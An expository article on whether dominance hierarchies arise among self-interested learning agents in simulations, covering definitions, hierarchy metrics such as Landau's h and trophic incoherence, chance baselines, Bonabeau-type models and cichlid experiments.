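# Do power hierarchies arise on their own among self-interested learning agents? The simulation evidence and the effect of starting conditions

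## What it means for a hierarchy to arise unprogrammed

A hierarchy is a lasting, mostly one-directional ordering of a group's members by dominance, influence or control. Armies and companies put theirs in writing, but hierarchies also form without written rules. In 1922 the Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described a "pecking order" among hens, in which some pecked all the others and some were pecked by all. In *The centennial of the pecking order*, Strauss, Curley and colleagues (2022) review the century of research that followed and find some kind of dominance hierarchy in nearly all animal societies. They attribute an animal's rank to a mixture of its own attributes, chance and social context.

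Nobody can fully separate those causes in a henhouse, because hens arrive with bodies, histories and instincts. In a simulation, the researcher sets everything the agents start with, and so can ask more narrowly whether agents that each pursue only their own reward and learn from experience form ranks when no rule assigns any. The researcher can also test how much the answer depends on what each agent had at the start.

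### The agents and how they learn

An agent is a unit in the program that makes its own choices. Some definitions are narrower, such as the one in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), which reserves the word for systems that adapt their behaviour to feedback from their actions. Many simulated agents never adapt, so it helps to define a learning agent separately, as one whose behaviour changes with the rewards or outcomes it has experienced.

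The oldest of the methods is the agent-based model, in which many agents follow their own rules and the researcher observes the group pattern that results. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, give the example of a flock of starlings, which moves as one even though each bird responds to its neighbours and none leads. Thomas Schelling brought the method into social science in the early 1970s with his models of residential segregation. A long-standing complaint about such models is that their agents often follow only a handful of if-then rules.

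Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed rules with training. An agent in some state picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent then adjusts its policy (the mapping from states to actions) to favour actions that brought higher rewards. When several agents train together, each is part of the others' environment, so the best action for one keeps changing as the others learn.

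An agent is self-interested here if its reward is based on its own outcome and not the group's. This definition excludes a fair amount of work on hierarchy among artificial agents. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025), for example, concerns agents that share a goal, so an agent that follows another gives up nothing.

A language-model agent makes its choices by prompting a large language model, usually with no further training during the simulation. A program called the harness builds the prompts, stores memories as text and carries out the actions. Anything the agent learns during a run is held in that stored text. But most of what shapes its behaviour comes from the text on which the developers trained the model, which is full of bosses, kings and pecking orders. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that emergence can be hard to distinguish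 from retrieval from training text. Their example is Project Sid, an experiment with up to 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft, where agents took up trades such as farming and guarding and followed tax rules. These institutions may have grown out of the agents' interactions, but the models' training text surely described them.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats how much to leave to the language model, rather than to written rules, as a central design decision. It cites a review in which most studies reported less variation among language-model agents than among people. In those cases, the review advises claiming only qualitative patterns at the group level.

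### Having more, making others yield, changing what others can do

People use "hierarchy" loosely for three conditions that can occur separately. Concentration is how unequally the members of a group hold some quantity, such as wealth or attention, whatever the relations between them. Dominance is a relation within a pair in which one member regularly takes the contested resource and the other yields. Power, in the sense that matters most for simulations, is the ability to change what others can do.

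Suppose first that three farmers, A, B and C, never meet. A has the best soil and stores 80 sacks of grain, while B and C store 10 each. None of them gives way to another, and B and C can do exactly what they could do if A's barn were empty. This is only a concentration of grain. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of concentration, is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 in a large group when one member holds everything. For these farmers it is 0.47, and the maximum for three holders is 0.67.

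Now suppose all three have the same amount of grain, and A and B arrive at the same well each morning. A always draws first. B always steps back, waits a minute and then draws just as much, though B is free to come at another hour. B yields every day but loses no grain or water, so this is dominance without concentration.

In the last version, the wells are private, the barns are equal, and no one has ever quarrelled, but the only bridge between A and B stands on C's land. C can stop A and B from trading by shutting the gate, so C has power over them without being richer or having won a quarrel.

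Animal researchers had some trouble distinguishing dominance from concentration. Strauss and colleagues recount that primatologists in the mid-twentieth century often used access to food or mates as a proxy for dominance, then found that aggression, mating and feeding were often only weakly correlated. The biologist Carlos Drews settled the matter with a definition that requires repeated aggressive or submissive encounters between the same two individuals, with a consistent winner and an opponent that yields by default instead of escalating. Neither a single win nor greater access to food meets this definition.

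The definition of power is less settled. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues, 2025) defines it broadly, as the ability to elicit particular behaviours in others. It treats control over resources as one dimension of power, which can rest on coercion, called dominance, or on leverage, the bargaining advantage of an animal that has something others want and cannot take by force. On that definition, A has power over B at the well. The narrower sense is easier to use with a simulation, where the researcher can list the actions open to B with and without A present, and compare the two lists.

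Power in the narrower sense can also shift without showing up in the totals. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) describes a country that once split its trade between two partners and now relies on one. The aggregate figures may look much the same, but the remaining partner has gained power over the country.

Hoarding means holding or taking more of a resource than one uses, so that others go without. A's 80 sacks of grain are a hoard if they came from a common field and B and C are hungry, but not if B and C eat well from their own plots. A researcher has to fix a period over which to judge use, because grain kept for a bad winter is of use when the winter comes. Hoarding does not require dominance. An agent that reaches the common store first can empty it without anybody yielding, though an empty store changes what the others can do.

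### Three senses of "not programmed"

Van Duijn and colleagues concede that even open-ended simulations contain design choices that influence the outcome. "Not programmed" can therefore only mean that the designer left out some particular thing, and the term is used for three quite different omissions.

In what one might call an *amplified lead*, no rule names a leader, but the rules favor whoever is already ahead. *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (Mao and Tino, 2026) simulates a population whose members gather food in groups of three. Each group picks a speaker, and an agent's chance of selection rises exponentially with its inherited ability score. Abler agents also get larger shares of the food, and ability affects the number of offspring. The program contains no list of ranks, and under some settings no stable ranking forms, so the model is informative. But a good part of the reason abler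 agents lead is already in the equations.

*Forced inequality* comes from the payoffs. An outcome is stable when no agent gains by changing its own action alone and when small disturbances die away. If every stable outcome is unequal, some agent will end up below another, and chance decides which. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) builds on a game of this kind, Chicken, in which each pair settles only when one side presses and the other gives way. The payoffs make each pair unequal, but they don't determine whether the pairs line up into a single order from top to bottom.

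In the remaining case, *avoidable inequality*, the agents end up ranked even though a stable equal outcome was available. Suppose two agents divide ten units by each naming a claim, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than ten. Five and five is stable because, while the other claims five, an agent that asks for six gets nothing and one that asks for four gets less. Seven and three is stable for the same reason. If a population of learners settles into a pattern where one type of agent always gets seven and the other three, the payoffs did not make that inequality necessary.

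The strong form of the question is whether self-interest and learning are enough to produce rank in a world that would have supported equality. Only cases of avoidable inequality can answer it, because in the other two cases the designer's rules partly explain the result. The designer supplied the mechanism behind an amplified lead, and the simulation measures how strong its effect is, while forced inequality comes from rules under which someone must lose.

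A model that rewards agents for being ahead and includes prizes that cannot be split isn't evidence about what learning agents do when equality is possible. Such models still seem useful for studying environments. Real environments do reward those who are ahead, and many prizes cannot be split, so a model with these features may resemble the world more closely than one without them.

Even a clean case of avoidable inequality would show only one way ranks can arise. Larooij and Törnberg point out that an agent-based model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a large-scale pattern, but not that it is necessary, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Their cautionary example is Schelling's segregation model, which seemed to explain segregated cities by mutual dislike but left out structural racism and discriminatory lending.

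Some cases are hard to classify. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes agents with the same architecture, information and network position, each of which minimises its own error in predicting how a shared canvas will develop. Some happened to predict better at a given moment. The others imitated them because that took less effort than generating something independently, and the imitation made the leaders' choices easier to predict, which strengthened their lead. This is an amplified lead, except that the advantage came from the other agents' behaviour and not from a written rule. It is unclear whether an equal arrangement would have been stable. The order also broke up whenever something unexpected appeared elsewhere on the canvas, so it hardly counts as a hierarchy under the definition above, which requires a lasting order.

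### Telling them apart

If all the agents in a group start with the same learning rule, resources and position, none of these can explain the ranks that follow. Chance must break the tie, because identical agents in mirror-image positions would otherwise always act alike. It enters through random numbers that set, for instance, the first weights of a neural network or the order in which agents meet.

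Chance is also why researchers repeat the simulation. A run is one complete execution, and a different random seed gives a different run. If agent number four ranks first in nearly every run, the set-up favours that agent, perhaps because of a programming error. Larooij and Törnberg note that some published findings in the field turned out to be software bugs. If different agents rank first in different runs, the set-up probably doesn't favour any of them. Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate groups of six agents and got 248 different rank orders.

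A study with few runs can miss uncommon outcomes. Mao and Tino use 20 runs for each setting, which is enough to show that results vary most between runs at intermediate mutation rates. But an outcome with a 10% chance of occurring in each run has about a 12% chance of never appearing in 20 runs.

Repeating a simulation cannot show which ingredient produced the hierarchy, so researchers remove ingredients one at a time, a procedure they call ablation. Rachum and colleagues suspected that agents need to recognise their opponents, so they gradually replaced the opponent's identity with random noise. The dominance relations weakened as the noise increased. An ablation tests only the ingredient it removes. To show that a ranking is more than an amplified lead, researchers have to remove the rule that favours the leader, but the checks that Mao and Tino report switch off mutation and the initial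 differences in ability instead. With language-model agents, one ingredient, the training text, is nearly impossible to remove.

An experimenter can also swap the starting endowments of the agents that finished first and last, then rerun the simulation. If the two agents trade ranks, their starting positions determined who led, whereas if they keep their ranks, something in the agents did. In a related test, Rachum and colleagues put trained agents into groups of untrained ones to see whether the old hierarchy would reappear.

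A further variant can distinguish forced from avoidable inequality, which the spread of winners across runs cannot do. It starts the whole group at the equal outcome and disturbs it slightly. The group drifts away for good if inequality is forced and returns if it is avoidable. In the avoidable case, the interesting figure is the share of runs from random starting points that end in a hierarchy.

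### What the agents start with

Four endowments recur in the simulations. The simplest is *wealth*, where some agents begin with more of whatever the simulation counts. *Ability* covers strength, skill and anything else that makes the same action succeed more often. Differences in ability can affect what kind of relation forms, as well as who wins. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), two agents were physically coupled and each maximised its own influence over its future. One dominated the other when they differed in strength, and they cooperated when they were about equally strong.

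*Assigned authority* is a right to act that the rules give to only one agent. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that earlier simulations of language-model agents around a shared resource all gave every agent the same role, actions and information. Its own simulation adds a boss or king who acts after seeing how much the others have taken. The farmer's bridge is an example of *position in a network*. An agent through which goods, messages or tasks must pass has routing control, meaning it can decide whether they pass and on what terms.

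These endowments tend to occur together. The king who moves last has a special right and also sees everyone else's choices, so researchers have to vary the two separately to find out which matters.

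## How to measure the depth of a hierarchy

Testing whether unequal starting wealth makes a hierarchy deeper requires a numerical measure of depth. Depth here means how many distinguishable levels a hierarchy has and how firmly each level ranks above the next. Some popular formulas measure neither of these, and no single formula measures both.

The formulas come from research on animal behaviour, which usually starts from a table of who beat whom, and from network science, which starts from a diagram of links. In *Hierarchy measure for complex networks*, Mones, Vicsek and Vicsek (2012) describe two corresponding meanings of "hierarchy". In an order hierarchy, each member has a value, and sorting the values gives the ranking. In a flow hierarchy, influence runs along links from higher levels to lower ones, so the pattern of links matters too.

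### Concentration

For N agents with holdings x₁ to x_N and an average holding of x̄, the Gini coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N²x̄)

The double sum counts every pair twice, once in each direction. For the farmers with 80, 10 and 10 sacks, four of the differences are 70 and the rest are zero, so the sum is 280. The denominator is 2 × 9 × 33.3, or 600, and 280/600 is the 0.47 given earlier. The highest possible value is (N − 1)/N, or 0.83 for six agents.

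The coefficient doesn't depend on who holds what. If the farmers swapped barns every year, it would stay at 0.47, though nobody would stay on top. In their review of ways to measure power in networks, Abeltino and colleagues classify concentration separately from measures of an actor's position. Researchers can also apply the formula to victories instead of wealth. *Social hierarchy position in female mice is associated with plasma corticosterone levels* (2019) reports a Gini coefficient of wins and losses, but it also reports linearity and steepness separately.

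### Linearity

A group is linear if one ranking fits all its dominance relations, with no loops in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. The usual index is Landau's h. Count for each agent the number of others it dominates, Vᵢ. In a linear group of six the counts are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is as spread out as they can be. The index puts that spread on a scale from 0 to 1:

h = 12/(N³ − N) × Σᵢ (Vᵢ − (N − 1)/2)²

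Researchers disagree about how high h must be for a hierarchy to count as strongly linear. The paper introducing *socialh*, a software package for ranking animals from their visits to feeding bins, gives 0.9 as the usual threshold. *The influence of social relationship on food tolerance in wolves and dogs* (2017) uses 0.75.

When two agents never met, or split their contests evenly, a common convention credits each with half a win, so h falls as the number of such pairs grows. A corrected version, h′, averages h over many recalculations, each of which picks a random winner for every pair that never met.

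The share of transitive triads is a more direct check. It is the fraction of three-agent sets that contain no loop, counting only sets in which all three pairs have a settled relation. *Social dominance and cooperation in female vampire bats* (2021) notes that excluding triads with a missing relation can make this measure more accurate than h′ when observations are sparse.

If every pair has a settled relation, either measure can be calculated from the other, because h = 1 − 24c/(N³ − N), where N is the group size and c is the number of looped triads. In a group of six, each looped triad lowers h by 0.11. A group of six with one looped triad therefore has an h of 0.89 and narrowly fails the 0.9 rule, although 19 of its 20 triads are transitive.

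### How firmly each rank stands above the next

Linearity does not measure how consistently the higher-ranked agent wins. If the higher-ranked agent in every pair wins 55% of a very large number of contests, h is 1, just as it would be if that agent won every time. Steepness distinguishes these two cases.

It usually starts from David's scores. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of contests between i and j that i won. Add up agent i's shares of wins to get wᵢ, and its shares of losses to get lᵢ. Its score is

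Dᵢ = wᵢ + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼwⱼ − lᵢ − Σⱼ Pⱼᵢlⱼ

The second term gives extra credit for beating opponents that win often, and the last term deducts more for losing to opponents that lose often. Adding N(N − 1)/2 to each score and dividing by N puts the scores on a scale from 0 to N − 1. Steepness is the absolute slope of a straight line fitted to the scores in rank order. *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups* uses the same slope but takes its scores from a version of the Elo ratings used in chess.

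If each of six agents always beats everyone ranked below it, their scores are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the steepness is 1. If the higher-ranked agent in every pair wins with probability p, the steepness is 2p − 1, which is 0.5 when p is 75% and 0.1 when p is 55%.

Steepness describes the margins but doesn't count levels. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, do both with a single parameter. They give each competitor a strength score s and assume that i beats j with probability

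1 / (1 + e^(−β(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Their model scales the scores so that two randomly chosen competitors are typically 1 apart. They define one level as the gap at which the stronger side wins 73% of the time. The parameter β, the depth of competition, is the number of levels between a typical pair. The number of levels between any two competitors is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the stronger one's chance of winning. A 73% chance is one level, 88% is two and 95% is three.

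Jerdee and Newman fitted the model to 15 sets of records. Depth was 0.68 for tournament Scrabble, 1.17 for online chess and 1.73 for international football. It was 4.25 for computer science departments, where a department counts as winning when another hires one of its doctoral graduates. The animal hierarchies were deeper still, at 6 for vervet monkeys, 26 for mice and about 100 for hyenas. The hyena figure means that the outcome between a typical pair was close to certain. It is not a count of ranks, since the data cover only 29 animals.

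They also allow for luck by supposing that a coin toss decides some fraction of contests, whatever the difference in strength. Many of the social hierarchies were deep and still had a clear share of upsets due to luck. Luck is hard to estimate in shallow competitions, because small differences in strength and frequent luck both produce many wins by the weaker side.

An older approach measured depth by counting the levels between the best player and the worst. Jerdee and Newman object that this range grows with the size of the sample. On their assumptions, the best and worst players are on average about 1.8β levels apart among six agents and about 3.5β apart among a hundred, even if the competition is otherwise the same. Their own measure still depends on who competes, since a tournament restricted to masters is shallow even if the game is deep across all its players.

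If the stronger agent wins every recorded contest in a simulation, the data put no upper limit on β, and the estimate depends heavily on the prior, which is the researcher's initial assumption about plausible depths. Jerdee and Newman acknowledge that the prior affects their figures when data are sparse.

### Measures that start from links

Some simulations record no contests, only who follows, pays or takes orders from whom. Ecologists have long assigned trophic levels to the species in a food web, with plants at the bottom and each consumer about one level above what it eats. *How directed is a directed network?* (MacKay, Johnson and Sansom, 2020) extends this idea to any network whose links have a direction, including those with no natural bottom level.

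For a dominance hierarchy, draw an arrow from each subordinate to the agent that dominates it. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight of the arrow from i to j, for example the number of times i yielded to j. The method looks for levels t that make every arrow climb as nearly as possible one step, by minimising

F = Σ wᵢⱼ(tⱼ − tᵢ − 1)² / Σ wᵢⱼ

The trophic incoherence is the smallest achievable value of F. It is 0 if every arrow climbs exactly one level and 1 if F is smallest when all agents are on the same level. MacKay and colleagues found an incoherence of 0.08 for the food web of a Scottish estuary and 0.63 for the flows of goods and services between American industries.

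To find the levels, solve one equation for each agent:

uᵢtᵢ − Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)tⱼ = vᵢ

Here uᵢ is the total weight of all arrows into and out of agent i, and vᵢ is the incoming weight minus the outgoing weight. Only differences between levels matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Mao and Tino print v with the opposite sign, which works only if the arrows point in opposite directions in the two formulas. If the arrows point the same way in both, their version gives a simple chain an incoherence of 4.

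Global reaching centrality, which Mones and colleagues introduced, measures how much further the best-placed agent's influence extends than everyone else's. Arrows must now point downward, from the influencer to the influenced. For each agent, find C(i), the share of the others that one can reach from it by following arrows. Then

GRC = Σᵢ (C_max − C(i)) / (N − 1)

where C_max is the highest of these shares. The direction of the arrows matters a great deal here. One leader with five direct followers has a GRC of 1, but with the arrows reversed it is 0.04. Trophic incoherence is the same either way.

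### Six agents in four arrangements

Four small networks illustrate the differences. In the star, one agent dominates the other five, and none of those five dominates another. In the chain, each agent dominates only the next. The ring is a chain whose last agent dominates the first. In the complete pecking order, every agent dominates all those below it. All arrows have weight 1, and the dominant agent wins every contest.

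In the star, the leader has trophic level 1 and the others have level 0, so every arrow climbs exactly one level. In the chain, the levels run from 0 to 5, and every arrow again climbs one level. The ring has no top because following its arrows leads back to the starting level, so all its levels are equal and its incoherence is 1.

In the complete pecking order, each agent has five arrows, one to or from every other agent, so u is 5 for everyone. If we choose levels that sum to zero, the other five levels add up to −tᵢ, and the equation becomes 6tᵢ = vᵢ. From top to bottom, v is 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5, so the levels are 0.83, 0.50, 0.17, −0.17, −0.50 and −0.83. Neighbours in the ranking are only a third of a level apart, and the whole range is 1.67.

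The incoherence is the average squared difference between each arrow's climb and 1. Of the 15 arrows, the five that join neighbours climb 1/3, four climb 2/3, three climb 1, two climb 4/3 and one climbs 5/3. The squared differences add up to 30/9, and dividing by 15 gives an incoherence of 0.22.

| | Star | Chain | Ring | Complete pecking order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a settled relation, of 15 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
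| Gini coefficient of the number of agents dominated | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Landau's h, half a win each for unsettled pairs | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0 | 1 |
| Transitive triads | none to count | none to count | none to count | 20 of 20 |
| Steepness | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0 | 1 |
| Range of trophic levels | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Trophic incoherence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Global reaching centrality | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
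| Ranks on the longest path down, a loop counting as one | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

(For the star's steepness, the five tied agents take ranks 2 to 6 in any order.)

Trophic incoherence is 0 for both a two-level star and a six-level chain, because it measures how neatly the arrows line up, regardless of how many levels there are. Czégel and Palla (2015), in *Random walk hierarchy measure*, made the same criticism of most earlier measures, which treated every network without loops as fully hierarchical. They proposed a measure designed to rank a pyramid of several widening levels above both a chain and a star. That ranking reflects a judgement about which shapes are more hierarchical, which a researcher interested in the number of ranks need not share.

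The range of levels reflects depth for the chain but not for the complete pecking order, which has the same six ranks but a range of only 1.67. Every arrow that skips ranks pulls the two agents it joins towards being one level apart, which compresses the scale. For N agents the range is 2(N − 1)/N, so even a complete pecking order of a thousand agents would span less than two trophic levels. Its incoherence is (N − 2)/(3N), which rises towards a third as ranks are added. Low or moderate incoherence therefore can't show whether a hierarchy is deep or shallow. Mao and Tino's incoherence cut-off of 0.45 for a stable hierarchy would admit everything in the table except the ring.

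When every pair has exactly one arrow, there is a simple reason for this. Some algebra on the formulas above gives

F = 1 − h × 2(N + 1)/(3N)

where h is Landau's index. In such a group the trophic calculation adds nothing to Landau's h except a change of scale. It is more useful in sparse networks, where h fails badly. The chain has an h of 0.03 because ten of its pairs never meet.

A ranking can also look more like a chain or a complete order depending on who attacks whom. *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies* (Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo, 2018) examined records of aggression from 172 animal groups. In 77% of them, the pattern was consistent with animals attacking anyone of lower rank, which tends to fill in the complete order. In another 13%, animals concentrated their attacks on those just below them, which leaves something closer to a chain. Two simulations with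 the same ranking could differ in the same way, so a researcher who compared only their trophic levels might mistake a difference in who met whom for a difference in depth.

### What chance produces

If six equal agents settle each of their 15 relations by tossing a coin, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible patterns. Only 720 of these (2.2%) are perfectly linear, one for each order in which the agents can be ranked, and the rest contain loops. In their Chicken simulations, Rachum and colleagues found loops in only 17 of the 248 distinct hierarchies.

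Smaller groups are much more likely to look orderly by chance. With three agents, 75% of all possible patterns are linear, compared with 38% with four and 12% with five.

The expected value of Landau's h follows from the same coin tosses. The number of agents that each one dominates has a variance of (N − 1)/4. Summing this over N agents and multiplying by 12/(N³ − N) gives 3/(N + 1). That is 0.43 for six agents, 0.6 for four and 0.75 for three, so a trio reaches the wolf study's threshold on average without any hierarchy. For thirty agents it is about 0.1, so an h that would be unremarkable in a small group can be strong evidence of a hierarchy in a large one.

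With six agents, 5.1% of all patterns have at most one looped triad. By the usual 5% standard, a single snapshot of six agents therefore differs significantly from chance only if it is perfectly linear. With five or fewer agents, even a perfectly linear snapshot does not. *Non-random associations in group housed rats (Rattus norvegicus)* (2021) gives an example from real data. The four groups had h′ values from 0.31 to 0.68, and although some of these look like moderate hierarchies, none differed significantly from chance.

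One linear group of six could easily be luck, but if coin tosses decided which agent dominated in each pair, 20 independent simulation runs would produce fewer than one linear group on average.

Sparse data distort the results in both directions. Missing relations lower the uncorrected h, so a real order can look weak. The correction raises the star's value from 0.43 to 0.71. But it also gives a group in which nobody has been observed an h′ of exactly 3/(N + 1), because it decides every missing relation at random.

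Too few contests make each pair look more unequal than it is. The directional consistency index takes the number of contests won by the more frequent winner in each pair, subtracts the number won by the other agent and divides by the total. If all the agents are equal, the index is 1 when each pair meets once, because one agent has to win, and averages 0.5 when each pair meets three times. An index of 0.5 could therefore mean strong dominance or very little data. For equal agents, the average falls to about 0.25 with ten contests per pair and 0.08 with a hundred.

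The remedy is to build the baseline by shuffling the observed data. The vampire bat study kept its record of encounters but randomised who had won each one, 5,000 times, and compared the observed measures with the resulting distribution. *The Role of Grunt Calls in the Social Dominance Hierarchy* (2016), a study of wild pigs called peccaries, tested its linearity index against 10,000 randomisations. This kind of baseline can preserve the gaps in the record, unlike the formula 3/(N + 1). The vampire bat study also recalculated its measures on increasing amounts of data to see how each one changed.

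Shuffling a network requires a different method. Mones and colleagues rewired the links at random while keeping the number of links into and out of each node the same. They also calculated GRC for random networks with 2,000 nodes and an average of three links per node, and got 0.06, compared with 0.997 for branching trees.

An amplified lead would beat a coin toss too, so a chance baseline cannot replace ablations.

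### What a study should report

Since no one number is enough, a study that claims a hierarchy emerged should report at least six things.

- The number of levels. For clear-cut relations, treat agents in a loop as sharing a rank and count the ranks on the longest path down. This count is fragile. If the lowest agent in the complete pecking order came to dominate the highest, all six would form one loop, and the count would drop from six to one. Where contests are noisy, it is better to estimate the top agent's chance of beating the bottom one and convert it into Jerdee and Newman's levels.

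- Steepness, together with the number of contests per pair. Two groups with six ranks each are quite different societies if the favourites win 55% of the time in one and always in the other.

- Persistence over time. A group can be perfectly linear every week under a different leader, so a series of high h values isn't enough. *Gαi2+ vomeronasal neurons govern the initial outcome of an acute social competition* (2020), a study of mice, averages how many places each animal moves in the ranking. If six agents took new ranks at random each time, they would move 1.9 places on average, and a lasting hierarchy should be well below that. The timing of the measurement matters as well. In *Phenotypic variability between Social Dominance Ranks in laboratory mice* (2018), linearity in the male cages rose over three weeks, and only in the third were all ten groups linear.

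- Variation across runs. If half the runs have an incoherence of 0.2 and the other half 1, the average of 0.6 describes none of them. The spread should appear beside the average, along with a note on whether the same agent tends to finish first.

- A chance baseline for the same number of agents, the same number of contests and the same gaps in the data.

- A separate figure for concentration, such as the Gini coefficient of wealth, with a statement of what the agents hold. The star has by far the most concentrated dominance in the table and only two ranks, while the complete pecking order has six ranks and less than half the star's Gini coefficient. A study that reported only the Gini coefficient would put the two in the wrong order of depth.

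## Pecking orders from repeated contests

An animal that has just won a fight is often more likely to win its next one, even against a stranger, and one that has just lost is often more likely to lose again. Biologists call these winner and loser effects. The review *Game theory in biology* describes them as common but not universal. They suggest that luck in the first few fights could create a pecking order among animals that start out equal.

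The simplest simulations of this idea use agents with fixed rules, which neither learn nor choose anything.

### Equal agents whose scores fade

The best-known of these models is the 1995 Bonabeau model, named after its lead author, Eric Bonabeau. Agents move at random on a grid, and two agents fight whenever one tries to move onto the other's square. Each agent has a score that rises when it wins and decays over time, and the difference between two agents' scores determines each one's chance of winning. All scores start equal, so both sides have an even chance in the first fights.

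Two agents are enough to show how equals can come apart. Suppose A leads B by D points and beats B with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

This is the same curve that Jerdee and Newman used, so a lead of one point is one level of depth. In each round the two fight with probability f, the winner gains a point, and then both scores lose a fraction μ of their value. On average, A's lead changes each round by about

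f(2p − 1) − μD

For a small lead D, 2p − 1 is about D/2, so fighting adds fD/2 to the lead and fading removes μD. The lead therefore tends to grow if f is more than twice μ, which makes equality unstable, and tends to disappear if f is less than twice μ.

Suppose scores fade by 10% a round. If the agents fight every round, the winner of the first fight has a 71% chance of winning the second, and the lead tends to grow to about 10 points, when the leader almost never loses. If they fight in three rounds out of ten, the lead settles near 2.6 points and the leader wins 93% of the time. If they fight only once in ten rounds, most of each gain fades before the next fight, and neither agent stays ahead for long.

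The model has an amplified lead built in, because past wins improve an agent's odds of winning again. It can show how often agents have to fight before the amplification exceeds the fading.

On the grid, crowding determines how often agents fight. In an example from *Sociophysics Simulations*, every agent's chance of winning stays at one half when agents fill 30% of the squares, but a hierarchy forms when they fill 40%. Malarz and Stauffer removed the grid in *Bonabeau model on a fully connected graph*, letting every agent meet every other, and still found an abrupt change from equality to permanent winners and losers.

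Unequal starting abilities seem to make little difference to whether a hierarchy forms. In *Phase diagram in Bonabeau social hierarchy model with individually different abilities*, Schulze and Stauffer gave each agent its own ability to win fights, and the overall pattern of equality at low density and hierarchy at high density barely changed. Ability could still affect which agents lead the hierarchy.

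Initial inequality may matter more. *Phase transition in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al* introduced a later version of the model in which a lead counts for more when the society is already unequal. The formula multiplies the score difference by σ, the spread of winning chances across the population. When everyone is nearly equal, σ is close to 0 and a small lead brings almost no advantage, while fading still removes the same fraction of it. In an analysis that follows only the average scores, small leads therefore always die out, however often the agents fight, and a hierarchy survives only if it starts out large. The simulations in *Sociophysics Simulations* held σ at 1 for the first ten steps so that a hierarchy could build up.

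In *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, Lacasa and Luque analysed both versions using averages of this kind. They confirmed the abrupt change in the original model but concluded that the later version has no true phase transition. In their analysis, the original rules make inequality unavoidable once fights are frequent enough. The later rules appear to leave equality stable, in which case the outcome depends on how the simulation begins. Random streaks, which the averages leave out, could still turn an equal group into a hierarchy.

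Even strong hierarchies in this model sometimes collapse, and new ones form with different leaders. Researchers calculate σ from all the agents' winning chances at a single moment because averaging over a long period would mix successive hierarchies.

### Deciding whether to fight

DomWorld, a simulation Charlotte Hemelrijk built to study primate groups, adds a choice between attacking an opponent and fleeing. Its agents live in a group and make this choice by following a fixed flowchart. Rachum and colleagues point out that the agents have no reward to maximise, so they aren't self-interested in the sense used here.

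Each DomWorld agent has a dominance value, and an agent with value a beats one with value b with probability a/(a + b). The winner's value then rises and the loser's falls, and both change more if the result was unexpected. For example, an agent with value 2 beats an agent with value 1 two times out of three. It gains a third of a step when it wins and drops two thirds of a step when it loses, so its average change is zero.

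DomWorld's hierarchies thus arise somewhat differently from Bonabeau's. On average, a leader's advantage neither grows nor fades, so chance gains and losses accumulate and the dominance values spread out. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022), in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, used the model to test whether this process, together with the agents' arrangement in space, could make hierarchies as linear as those of real animals. The usual alternative explanation is that such linearity requires more sophisticated abilities, such as inferring that A outranks C after seeing A beat B and B beat C.

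Hierarchies can form even when agents have very little information. Hobson and colleagues simulated groups of ten in which each agent knew its own record of wins and losses but could not identify its opponents. Winner effects, loser effects and combinations of the two all produced basic hierarchies in most groups, with agents attacking anyone of lower rank. More selective patterns were rare. With realistic effect strengths, at most 2.3% of the groups concentrated their attacks on the lowest-ranked members, and at most 1.8% on those just below the attacker. About 22% of the real animal groups had one of these two patterns, so those animals probably used information that the simulated agents lacked.

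Other models come closer to representing self-interested agents. In one by Lee Dugatkin, an agent fights only if it estimates that its ability relative to the opponent's exceeds a fixed threshold. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* (Kura, Broom and Kandler, 2016) lets each agent choose its own threshold. The choice is strategic, because a cautious agent avoids damaging fights but gives up wins that would make later fights easier.

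### The same fish in a different order

In *Individual differences versus social dynamics in the formation of animal dominance hierarchies*, Chase, Tovey and colleagues (2002) tested whether attributes or luck in early fights decide rank among cichlids, a family of tropical fish. When the same animals start again, they should return to their old order if attributes decide rank, but form a different one if luck does. The researchers concluded that attributes play a significant part, but that high proportions of linear groups also require social interaction.

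*The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (Chase and Lindquist, 2016) compiles results from experiments in which fish established who dominated whom and then spent two weeks apart, long enough to forget one another as individuals. When they met again, the same fish dominated in 94% of isolated pairs, but in only 75% of the pairs within groups of four, and 73% of those groups formed a different order. A *pecking order press release* on the work reports that there were 31 isolated pairs and that all four fish changed rank in 18% of the groups.

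If each pair within a group had independently repeated its result 94% of the time, about 69% of the groups would have kept their order, but only 27% did. If ranks had been assigned again at random, only 4% of the groups would have kept their order, and all four fish would have changed rank in 38%. The fish's attributes clearly mattered in groups, though much less than in isolated pairs.

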